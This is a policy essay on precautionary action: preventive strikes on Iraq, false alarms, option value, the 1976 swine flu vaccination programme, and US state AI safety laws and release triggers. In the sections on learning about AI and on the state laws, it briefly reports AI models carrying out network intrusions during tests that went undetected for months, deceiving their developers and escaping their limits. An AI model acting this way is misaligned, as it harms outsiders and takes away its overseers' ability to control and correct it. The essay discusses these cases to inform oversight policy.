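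Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and had other reasons to want a bomb, so the raid cannot explain all of the growth. But Saddam told Jafar after the attack that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By mid-August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch had warned that the bombing might have "heightened Iraq's interest" in nuclear weapons, in an assessment quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

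The raid also made Iraq harder to watch. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. In June 1983, almost two years after the secret programme began, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". Inspectors also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing of June 2025.

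By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and secret plans for 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. Fields thinks Iraq could well have been able to build a bomb by the mid-to-late 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait and set off the war that exposed the programme. Reiter argues that even without the raid, Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991, because its scientists had not solved several weapon design problems. These judgements suggest that the raid had achieved little by 1991 and that Israel was lucky Iraq did not build a bomb later in the decade.

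Whether a strike seems to have worked can depend on when someone judges it. Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of completing a bomb. A strike cuts this to zero for five years, but the country then works harder and the chance rises to 6% a year. After five years, the chance that it has a bomb is zero with the strike and about 10% without it. The strike continues to look like a success for more than seven years, but after ten years the chance is 27% with the strike and 18% without it.

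Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief in International Security, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that strikes work best against countries with little nuclear infrastructure, which may find rebuilding too costly. Syria, for example, did not have the scientific capacity to rebuild the reactor Israel bombed in 2007. A strike against a country that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel may lead it to build a bomb sooner. Strikes are therefore most likely to work at an early stage, when the evidence that the target wants a bomb is usually weakest. A thesis described in History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* concludes that later strikes will be less effective because countries have learned to disperse and harden their facilities.

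### The cost of the Iraq war

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, expected a war to cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Lawrence Lindsey, President Bush's economic adviser, had suggested $100 billion to $200 billion. In *Blood and Treasure* (2023), Neta Crawford of Brown University's Costs of War project calculated that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria, and that the total would reach about $2.9 trillion including veterans' care until 2050. Even with a generous allowance for inflation, the amount already spent is more than 15 times Daniels's forecast.

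Crawford's total includes the later campaign against Islamic State. At least part of that campaign belongs in the total, because the group grew out of the insurgency that followed the invasion. William Nordhaus's high estimate from before the war, $1.9 trillion, looks close to Crawford's total, but the match is partly a coincidence because more than half of his estimate came from higher oil prices and slower economic growth.

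The Costs of War project estimates that violence killed between 280,000 and 315,000 people in Iraq from 2003 to 2023, most of them civilians. About 4,500 American troops also died. Estimates that include indirect deaths, such as those caused by the collapse of health care, are higher and much less certain. Hagopian and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Iraqi households for *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (2013) and estimated about 405,000 more deaths than would have occurred without the war, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to 751,000.

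Some people had forecast deaths on this scale. In November 2002 the British medical charity Medact estimated that a war without nuclear weapons could kill between 48,000 and 260,000 people during the fighting and the three months after it. The invasion killed far fewer, and most deaths came in the years of insurgency and civil war that followed. Medact had expected a civil war to add only about 20,000.

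Insurgents and militias did much of the killing. Those deaths still count towards H, which measures the harm that follows from an action, regardless of who is to blame. A full account would subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, since Saddam's government would have gone on killing its opponents.

Whether the war could have passed the break-even test depends on the size of H. Stern and Wiener considered a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would kill 500,000 people, or about 9.6% over ten years. If the war would have removed that danger completely, and its financial cost is left out, then an expected 10,000 deaths from the war put the break-even probability at 2%, and the war passed easily. If planners expected 300,000 deaths, the break-even probability was 60%, and the war failed by a wide margin.

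It would be unfair to expect planners to have known the higher figure, but they could have allowed for the possibility. If they had given a 20% chance to 300,000 deaths and an 80% chance to 10,000, the expected toll would have been 68,000 and the break-even probability 13.6%, already too high for the war to pass. Stern and Wiener judged that the analyses made before such actions had been "seriously incomplete", which can easily happen when planners leave out the bad outcomes of their own action.

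### False alarms outside war

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, by collecting 88 cases that critics had called false alarms in health and environmental policy. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

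Only four of the 88 passed:

- the American response to swine flu in 1976, in which a vaccination programme caused some deaths;
- restrictions on saccharin, an artificial sweetener once suspected of causing cancer;
- restrictions on food irradiation;
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. The evidence on another third was still uncertain or disputed. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, and regulations that reduced one risk while increasing another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that genuine false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored.

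The review is good evidence that critics use the term too loosely, since they had reason to choose their strongest examples and most of those failed. But the 88 cases are accusations, mostly from four publications, so four out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautionary rules turn out to be needless. To measure that, researchers would have to follow a random sample of precautionary rules until the evidence on each was clear. Such a sample would include rules that needlessly stopped a product before anyone had heard of it, which critics seldom cite.

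The definition also keeps the count low, because showing that something is harmless is very hard and a false alarm can stay among the disputed cases for decades. If every disputed case proved harmless, the number of genuine false alarms could rise from four to about 33, or 38% of the total. The review also counts acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, although an American assessment in 1996 found no known harm to most forests. That classification is reasonable, but a rule against a real but small risk can still cost more than it saves, and the review does not test for this.

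False alarms can do harm even when they lead to no regulation. Hansen and Tickner exclude the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. Many British parents refused it anyway, and measles returned. The comparison between false alarms and ignored dangers is also weak, because the agency had searched specifically for ignored dangers in an earlier volume instead of drawing both groups from the same set of decisions.

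The review is more useful on the kind of harm that false alarms cause. In its four genuine cases, the harm was mainly economic, except for the deaths in the swine flu case. This fits the view that a mistaken rule usually does much less damage than a mistaken war, though four cases are too few to settle the matter.

### How restrictions on AI could do harm

A side effect that only costs money raises the break-even probability, while one that increases the original danger can make the action pointless. Take the earlier example in which the catastrophe would cost 100, the action removes a fifth of the danger, and its cost and harm total 2. It breaks even at 10%. An extra cost of 1 raises this to 15%. Now suppose instead that the action has a 30% chance of shifting development to careless groups, which would increase the danger by half. The average reduction is then

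0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.01.

The action now makes catastrophe slightly more likely, and no probability can justify it.

| Side effect | Could it increase the original danger? | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Development moves to less careful groups | Yes | Jobs and revenue |
| Rapid catch-up after a halt | Yes | Little |
| Concentrated power | Yes, if those in control are careless or unchecked | Less competition, political abuse |
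| Delayed medical and scientific gains | Only if they include defences | Lives and income |
| Lost credibility after a false alarm | Yes, if people ignore a later true warning | Political support for safety work |

Lost revenue and higher prices only cost money. Delayed medical gains cost lives as well, even when they leave the danger from AI unchanged.

#### Development moving elsewhere

No government has halted frontier AI, so evidence about the effects of a halt has to come from other industries. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful case because mining, like training AI models, needs many specialised computers and a lot of electricity. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's mining power fell from about 46% in April 2021 to almost nothing after the ban. The United States became the largest host of mining within months. In September,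 China's recorded share jumped back to about 22%, which suggests many miners had carried on in secret.

Frontier training would be harder to move or hide than cryptocurrency mining. A miner can load machines onto a truck, but a large AI data centre takes years to plan and supply with power. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres, which also suggests that relocation would be difficult. But if one country stops, rivals that already have their own data centres can continue without moving anything. Whether that increases the danger depends on how far behind they are and whether they take less care.

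A government can reduce the problem by applying its rules to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer trained it. This gives foreign companies a reason to comply, though it doesn't affect military programmes that don't sell their models. Limits that could make a country lose its lead are safer as part of a verified agreement. Compulsory tests and better security at laboratories give rivals much less of an advantage, so a country can more easily adopt them alone.

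#### Rapid catch-up

During a halt on large training runs, researchers could keep finding more efficient methods, and manufacturers could keep making better chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, training on the same chips after a two-year halt could achieve as much as training with eight times the computing power before it. The first new model might then be far more capable than the last one before the halt, with no intermediate models in which people could have found faults.

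The halt would replace several small steps in AI capability with one large one, without making AI more capable than it would otherwise have been by that date. The step might be smaller than the calculation implies, because researchers learn partly by training large models, and chip makers would invest less if demand fell. There is no direct evidence on how large these effects would be.

A gradual restart would deal with much of the problem. If regulators allowed each new model only twice the effective computing power of the last one they had tested, an eightfold gain would take three steps. They would have to count gains from better methods as well as from chips, which is difficult when companies keep their methods secret.

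#### Concentrated power

Rules with high fixed costs favour large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 websites responded to the European Union's data protection law. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. These changes had faded overall by the end of the year but persisted in advertising.

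Supporters of AI restrictions can answer that few companies can afford to train a frontier model anyway, and that a halt would bind the leaders most. This answer works well for a halt that applies to everyone, but less well for a licensing system that admits only two or three companies, and worse still for one that leaves a government as the only developer. A group with sole control of very capable AI might use it to seize power. Without competitors or critics, it might also miss faults in its own models.

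Size thresholds can exempt small developers that pose little risk. Licences should depend on published standards, and developers should be able to appeal licensing decisions to a court. Outside inspectors should have access to government projects as well as private ones. Giving restrictions an expiry date also helps, because the companies that benefit from them will lobby to keep them.

#### Delayed medical and scientific gains

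Even modest medical benefits from AI would save many lives. If a halt delayed tools that would have prevented 1% of the world's deaths, about 620,000 more people would die for each year of delay. A one-year halt would then have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.008 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. That is a hundredth of the cut needed if AI would have prevented every death.

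The harm a restriction does depends heavily on which models it covers. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists around the world, and its training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. A limit set for frontier models would not affect systems of that size. But general models are becoming more useful in research, so an exemption for specialised systems would protect only part of the benefit. Clinical trials take years, and where they are the bottleneck, a short halt in AI development may delay treatments by less than the length of the halt.

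During a halt, a government could pay for specialised medical systems and let approved researchers keep using existing frontier models. It should take particular care not to delay work on vaccines and software defences, because delays there could leave people more exposed to an attack by someone using an existing AI model.

#### Lost credibility

People pay less attention to warnings after false alarms. Simmons and Sutter tested this with American tornado records in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raising expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. Similarly, when the United States warned in the winter of 2021–22 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, several European governments doubted it, partly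 because they remembered the mistaken American intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate danger.

The episode also shows why false alarms are hard to identify. OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and had not claimed that harm was certain. When a precaution ends without a disaster, the danger may have been imaginary, or the precaution may have worked. A government that halts AI development may never find out which was true, unlike tornado forecasters, who learn within hours whether a warning was right.

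A government can protect its credibility by publishing its estimate of the probability of catastrophe before it acts. If it estimates 10% and no catastrophe happens, that does not show the estimate was wrong. It should also make some predictions that others can check soon, such as which dangerous tasks the next models will be able to do. In early 2022 the United States released unusually specific intelligence about Russia's plans, and the invasion made its later warnings easier to believe.

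## Acting in stages while learning

A government that fears a future harm can usually take a cheap step now, learn from it, and decide on the expensive step later.

### Option value

Two papers from 1974 explain the source of option value, the gain from keeping a choice open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Claude Henry studied similar choices in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A government can put off building on the land until it knows more, but it cannot bring the wilderness back once it has built. So when better information is coming, an irreversible step needs a larger expected benefit than a comparison of average outcomes suggests.

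Suppose there is a 12% chance of a harm that would cause a loss of 100, and an action costing 10 would prevent it completely. The expected loss from never acting is 12, so acting now is worthwhile under the break-even formula. But suppose a study costing 1 would establish after a year whether the threat is real. A government that does the study first pays for the action only if the threat is real.

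Whether it should study first depends on when the harm would strike. Let x be the number of those 12 percentage points that fall within the year of the study. The expected cost of studying first is

1 + x + 0.1 × (12 − x) = 2.2 + 0.9x.

| Points that fall within the year | Cost of the study | Expected harm during the study | Expected cost of acting afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
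| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.3 | 10.3 |

Acting now costs 10, so studying first is better only if x is below about 8.7. In the top row, studying first saves 6.9. In the bottom row, most of the danger comes before the study produces an answer, so the government should act at once.

A temporary measure can make waiting worthwhile even then. If the government in the bottom row spends 2 on a safeguard that prevents two-thirds of the harm during the year, the expected harm falls from 9 to 3. The chance that a real threat remains at year's end rises from 3% to 9%, so the expected cost of acting afterwards is 0.9. The total, including the study, is 6.9, which is less than the cost of acting now.

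The study must also be able to change the decision. Many tests for hidden faults in AI models may miss most of the faults. If a test never raised a false alarm but detected only a tenth of real threats, a clean result would lower the probability of a threat from 12% to about 11%. That is still above the 10% break-even point, so the government would act whatever the test found, and the money spent on the test would be wasted.

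### Irreversible harm on both sides

People on both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value. Human extinction is irreversible, which is a reason to restrict AI early. A company can withhold a model's weights now and publish them next year, but it cannot get them back once it has published them.

Some restrictions also have irreversible effects. A government cannot bring back people it kills in an air strike, or patients who die while a moratorium delays their treatment. A law that is easy to repeal on paper may be hard to repeal in practice, because officials and companies come to depend on it. Money spent on an unnecessary safety test can't be recovered either, but the amount is small.

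Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, favours measures that a government can strengthen or withdraw as it learns. It counts against a war much more than against a six-month testing rule. It also counts against waiting when there is good evidence that the last chance to prevent the harm will soon pass. Defenders of the 2026 war with Iran claimed that the last chance was about to pass, but their own estimate left a year or more for diplomacy.

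### How fast to adopt AI

Economists who apply this reasoning to AI disagree about whether caution means going slower. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. In the model, each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage.

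Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it in time. The yearly risk that an industry is caught by the disaster therefore starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. Even in the least dangerous industries, being caught would wipe out all the benefit of future production, worth about 50 years of current output. To compensate for the risk, the technology has to raise output by 0.005 × 50, or 25%.

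After twenty years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and the required gain falls with it. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the model's formula implies that the least dangerous industries should wait about 18 years before adopting it. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if growth rises to 3.8%, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. The longer delay is justified only when the possible damage is large. When it is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

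In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest either taxing its use or banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, while letting other industries choose whether to use it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that society in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learns about harms just by letting time pass. If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption also slows learning. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before a product is on the market.

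An invented example in Gans's framework covers two years. AI brings a gain of 10 a year if it is harmless and a net loss of 20 a year if it is harmful, and there is a 35% chance that it is harmful. If society could learn nothing from using AI, it should not use it, because the expected result is a loss of 0.5 a year. But using AI everywhere in the first year reveals for certain whether it is harmful, while using it in half the economy has a 50% chance of revealing the harm if there is any. If no harm appears, society uses AI everywhere in the second year.

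| Use in the first year | Expected gain if society can withdraw AI | Expected gain if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half the economy | 2.75 | 1 |
| The whole economy | 6 | −1 |

If withdrawal is possible, society should adopt AI everywhere at once, despite an expected small loss in the first year. Otherwise, a partial trial is best. If a laboratory could find out for certain without anyone using AI, waiting for its answer would be worth 6.5, more than any option in the table.

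The two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman write that early use might speed up learning and justify trials in a few industries. Gans accepts that irreversibility can justify delay. His examples are harms that societies survive, such as lost jobs, and his argument is weak for human extinction because nobody would be left to apply what was learned.

Neither model fits catastrophic risk from AI well. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without a disaster is always reassuring, but if the danger depends on abilities that AI systems do not yet have, such years are weak evidence about later systems. Both models also concern the use of AI across the economy. An AI system that escaped from its developer's computers could do harm before any customer had used it, and slow adoption in hospitals and banks would not prevent that. The network intrusions of 2026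 began during tests, so even learning about AI in the laboratory can put outsiders at risk.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976 the US government had to decide how to respond to a possible influenza pandemic while it was still learning how likely one was. In January, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, began to fall ill, and one died. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. People under 50 had no immunity to the new virus.

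*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that the virus made 13 soldiers severely ill, one of whom died, and infected up to 230. Estimates at the time put infections as high as 500. The virus did not spread beyond the base, and doctors did not detect it there after 9 February.

#### One decision instead of two

Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reconstructed what happened next at the request of a later health secretary, Joseph Califano. On 10 March the CDC's expert advisers met to discuss the virus. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

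One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of using it, but he got no answer. The CDC's staff had already rejected storage because the vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before then. Officials also feared being accused of leaving a life-saving vaccine in a refrigerator.

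Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, so the government had about two weeks to order production. In a memorandum, the CDC's director, David Sencer, treated making the vaccine and vaccinating the whole population as a single "go or no go" decision with that deadline. He described a pandemic as a "strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans". Most private estimates had put the odds against a pandemic, but within a week Mathews was presenting one as certain. Caveats disappeared from the public case against Iraq in 2002 in a similar way.

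President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month, promising vaccine for everyone. Trials then showed that one dose did not protect children. The manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects. Congress passed the necessary law only in August, after an unexplained outbreak in Philadelphia, later identified as Legionnaires' disease, had frightened the public.

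#### Forty million vaccinations

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. The deaths were weak evidence against the vaccine. A CDC official explained that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, so some would die soon after vaccination by chance. But the CDC gave these figures only after the panic had begun.

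The states resumed vaccinations, and in about ten weeks the programme vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Then doctors in several states reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death, in people who had recently had the vaccine. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never restarted mass vaccination.

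By January the CDC estimated that the vaccine gave about one recipient in 105,000 Guillain-Barre syndrome and killed about one in 2 million. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reported a fuller count of 1,098 cases nationwide between October and January, including 532 in people who had recently had the vaccine. Some of the 532 would have developed the syndrome anyway, so the paper estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in total. According to NEJM Clinician, estimates of the risk in the six weeks after vaccination range from four to almost eight times the normal level.

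The pandemic never came. That autumn, only one known case of swine flu had no direct link to pigs.

#### Whether the programme was a mistake

Critics called the programme a fiasco, and Sencer lost his job. Three decades later, he and his CDC colleague J. Donald Millar still defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They put its direct cost at $137 million and argued that it is better to err by doing too much about a deadly threat than too little. They conceded that the decision to begin vaccinating deserved "serious question and debate".

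Their defence is stronger than the programme's reputation suggests. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and the vaccine would have saved half of them. At one death per 2 million vaccinations, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. The programme would then have saved more lives than it took, on average, if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.4%. The advisers' lowest private estimate was well above that.

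But this calculation compares vaccinating everyone with never vaccinating anyone. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that making the vaccine and giving it should have been separate decisions. The two-week deadline applied only to production. No vaccine was ready for the public until the autumn, so Ford could have ordered it in March, let the states prepare, and waited until September to decide whether to use it, without any loss of protection.

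Officials would also have gained evidence during those months. If the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and a coming pandemic had an 80% chance of causing a second outbreak by October, the absence of a second outbreak lowered the chance of a pandemic to about 2%. Vaccinating everyone might still have passed the test on lives alone. But officials could have considered vaccinating only the people at highest risk, and Ford could have changed course without breaking a promise. Sencer and Millar agree that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

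Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred to start mass vaccination only after a second outbreak of a size specified in advance. Sceptical state officials told them that the states could have planned and completed vaccination within two months if the virus had reappeared. This is doubtful, because the programme vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November, and at that rate it would have needed 33 weeks to reach the whole population. A visible outbreak would have made people more willing to be vaccinated and officials quicker to act, but perhaps not enough to make vaccination four times faster. Storing the vaccine until a second outbreak would have been a good choice only if the states could have vaccinated people faster than the virus spread.

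AI policy offers similar pairs of decisions. A government can develop inspection equipment, train staff and pass emergency powers without halting any training run. These steps cost far less than a halt and make it possible to impose one at short notice. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 abilities for responding to an AI crisis, and judged that governments could seldom use one in time unless they had prepared it beforehand. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they rated 12 of the 13 as having no substitute, so lacking any one of those could ruin the response. The ratings are preliminary, but they support preparing before the evidence is strong enough to justify a halt.

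### Laws that produce evidence

The government could watch for swine flu because doctors reported cases and laboratories tested samples. The companies that build AI models hold much of the equivalent information about AI, and governments may never see it unless they require companies to release it. Such a law can be worth passing even when the probability of catastrophe is low, because it costs little and improves later decisions.

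Governments can require tests before a model's release and make companies disclose how testers worked, how much time and access they had, and whether the company could suppress bad results. They can require reports of harm after release, since tests reveal little about how millions of people will use a model. They can also protect outside researchers, who often have to break through a model's safeguards to study misuse. Many companies' terms of service forbid this, so researchers who do it risk losing access or being sued. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

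Asking for more evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when opponents of regulation used calls for evidence to play down the dangers. Tobacco companies stressed the uncertainties in studies, and oil companies misled the public about climate change while their own researchers expected severe harm.

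These precedents show that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that every such demand is dishonest. A useful test is whether the people who ask for more evidence also support the rules that would produce it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. A company that calls the evidence too weak for regulation while opposing disclosure is helping to keep the evidence weak. In the option value example, studying first was worthwhile because the study had a known cost, ended on a fixed date and could change the decision. That reasoning doesn't support a call for "more research" that sets no end date and doesn't say how the results would affect the decision.

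### The American state laws

California's SB 1047 was an early test of this argument. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, pay for yearly outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

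During the debate over SB 1047, Transformer noticed a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", often from people who doubted that AI models would ever pose catastrophic risks. They implied that the bill lacked evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But the bill's audits and incident reports would have provided some of the missing evidence. Newsom had better reason to hesitate over its limit on releases, which could have kept a useful model off the market because of a mistaken estimate of its risk. The veto stopped both this restriction and the less burdensome measures for gathering evidence.

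California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. It includes no general power to block a release and does not require audits. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's sets a shorter reporting deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), and Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

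| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plans, shutdown ability, audits, incident reports, limits on release | Nothing, because it never took effect |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | What companies promise, and some of what goes wrong |
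| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Similar information, sooner |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Whether outside auditors agree with a company's account |

A published framework sets out what a company says it will do, so regulators and journalists can check for later breaches, but it does not measure the danger. Incident reports come closer to measuring it, because they can show how often models escape their limits and whether the rate is rising.

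But companies can report only what they notice. Anthropic did not discover its model's April 2026 intrusion until July, and a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days would not have exposed it sooner, because it starts only when the company discovers the incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that clearly increase the danger. A break-in during a test that injures nobody may not count. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and if an AI law leaves near misses out, regulators lose much of the evidence available before a catastrophe.

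Audits could find what companies overlook, provided the auditors can examine logs and test models themselves. But Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about tenfold in 2027, so the first auditors would examine models very different from those lawmakers had in mind. To get the evidence in time to use it, a state could start audits earlier and now require companies to search their past records for incidents.

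## Setting triggers and deciding who judges

Audits and incident reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. The swine flu advisers of 1976 never settled what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of using it. A trigger settles such a question because it is an observation, named in advance, that starts or ends an action.

A usable trigger specifies what to observe, how to measure it, who decides whether it has happened, what action must follow and by when, and what would end the action. "We will pause if our models become dangerous" specifies almost none of this.

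The observation must also be strong enough evidence to justify the action. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous and would act at 10%. It needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, meaning evidence that is 11 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. An alarm that goes off for 55% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones would be enough. If it went off for 20% of safe models, the ratio would be only 2.75, and an alarm would raise the probability to 2.7%.

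### Panic and delay

Naming the observation in advance protects against panic. Suppose officials worry about 20 unrelated kinds of alarming event, each with a 5% chance of happening in a given year even if there is no threat. The chance that at least one happens is 64%, so officials who treat whichever event occurs as the warning they were waiting for will panic needlessly in most years.

Setting triggers in advance also protects against delay. Each new AI model is usually only somewhat more capable than the last, so no particular day stands out as the time to act, and people who would bear the cost of acting can always ask for one more test.

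A trigger has to come well before the danger does. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length roughly triples in the meantime, so the company has to start building when models can do tasks about a third as long as the dangerous ones.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such commitments among the features that AI companies' policies share. These commitments include promises to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before safeguards are ready. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests behind such promises to tripwires, because a company can decide its response in advance without predicting when a model will reach the threshold.

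### How triggers fail

Many triggers are too vague. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining or using them. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the assistance was significant. A clearer trigger might be that novices with the model complete a harmless but equally difficult laboratory task twice as often as novices without it.

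A test can also stop being useful, as Anthropic's best tests of automated research did once models scored near the maximum. A company can decide in advance to treat this as a trigger. Once the test can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, the company acts as if the model were above it until someone builds a better test.

A company that writes its own trigger can rewrite it, and has the most reason to do so when the trigger is about to cost it money. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Some revision is sensible, since the early thresholds were partly guesses. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. One protection would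 be to let stricter triggers take effect immediately but delay looser ones by several months, with the company's reasons made public.

Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. They argue that without enforcement, developers tend to abandon voluntary restraint under pressure to keep up with rivals.

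### Two burdens of proof

Under the rule "act when danger is shown", a company adds safeguards or stops only if the evidence establishes a danger. Under "act unless safety is shown", it does so unless the evidence establishes that the model is safe enough. The two rules lead to different decisions only when tests are inconclusive, as tests of frontier models often are.

The burden of proof also affects how hard companies look for danger. A company that has to act only on proof of danger has a reason not to test, since a bad result may force it to withdraw a product. If it has to prove safety instead, missing evidence counts against it. But a regulator who dislikes the company or fears blame can always find the proof insufficient, which in effect bans the product.

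The burden of proof should depend on how much loss the action itself would cause. Suppose inconclusive tests leave a 5% chance of a serious harm. One of the hypothetical actions described earlier broke even at 0.5% and another at 10%, so a 5% chance would justify the first but not the second. Requiring proof of safety makes sense for measures that cause little loss and that a company can withdraw, such as filters on a chatbot's answers. Whoever wants to start a preventive war should bear the burden of proof. A pause in training would cause more loss than a filter and far less than a war, so the right burden depends on how long the pause lasts and whether rivals pause too.

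### Anthropic's safeguards decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still working out whether Opus 4 required the protections, and explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.
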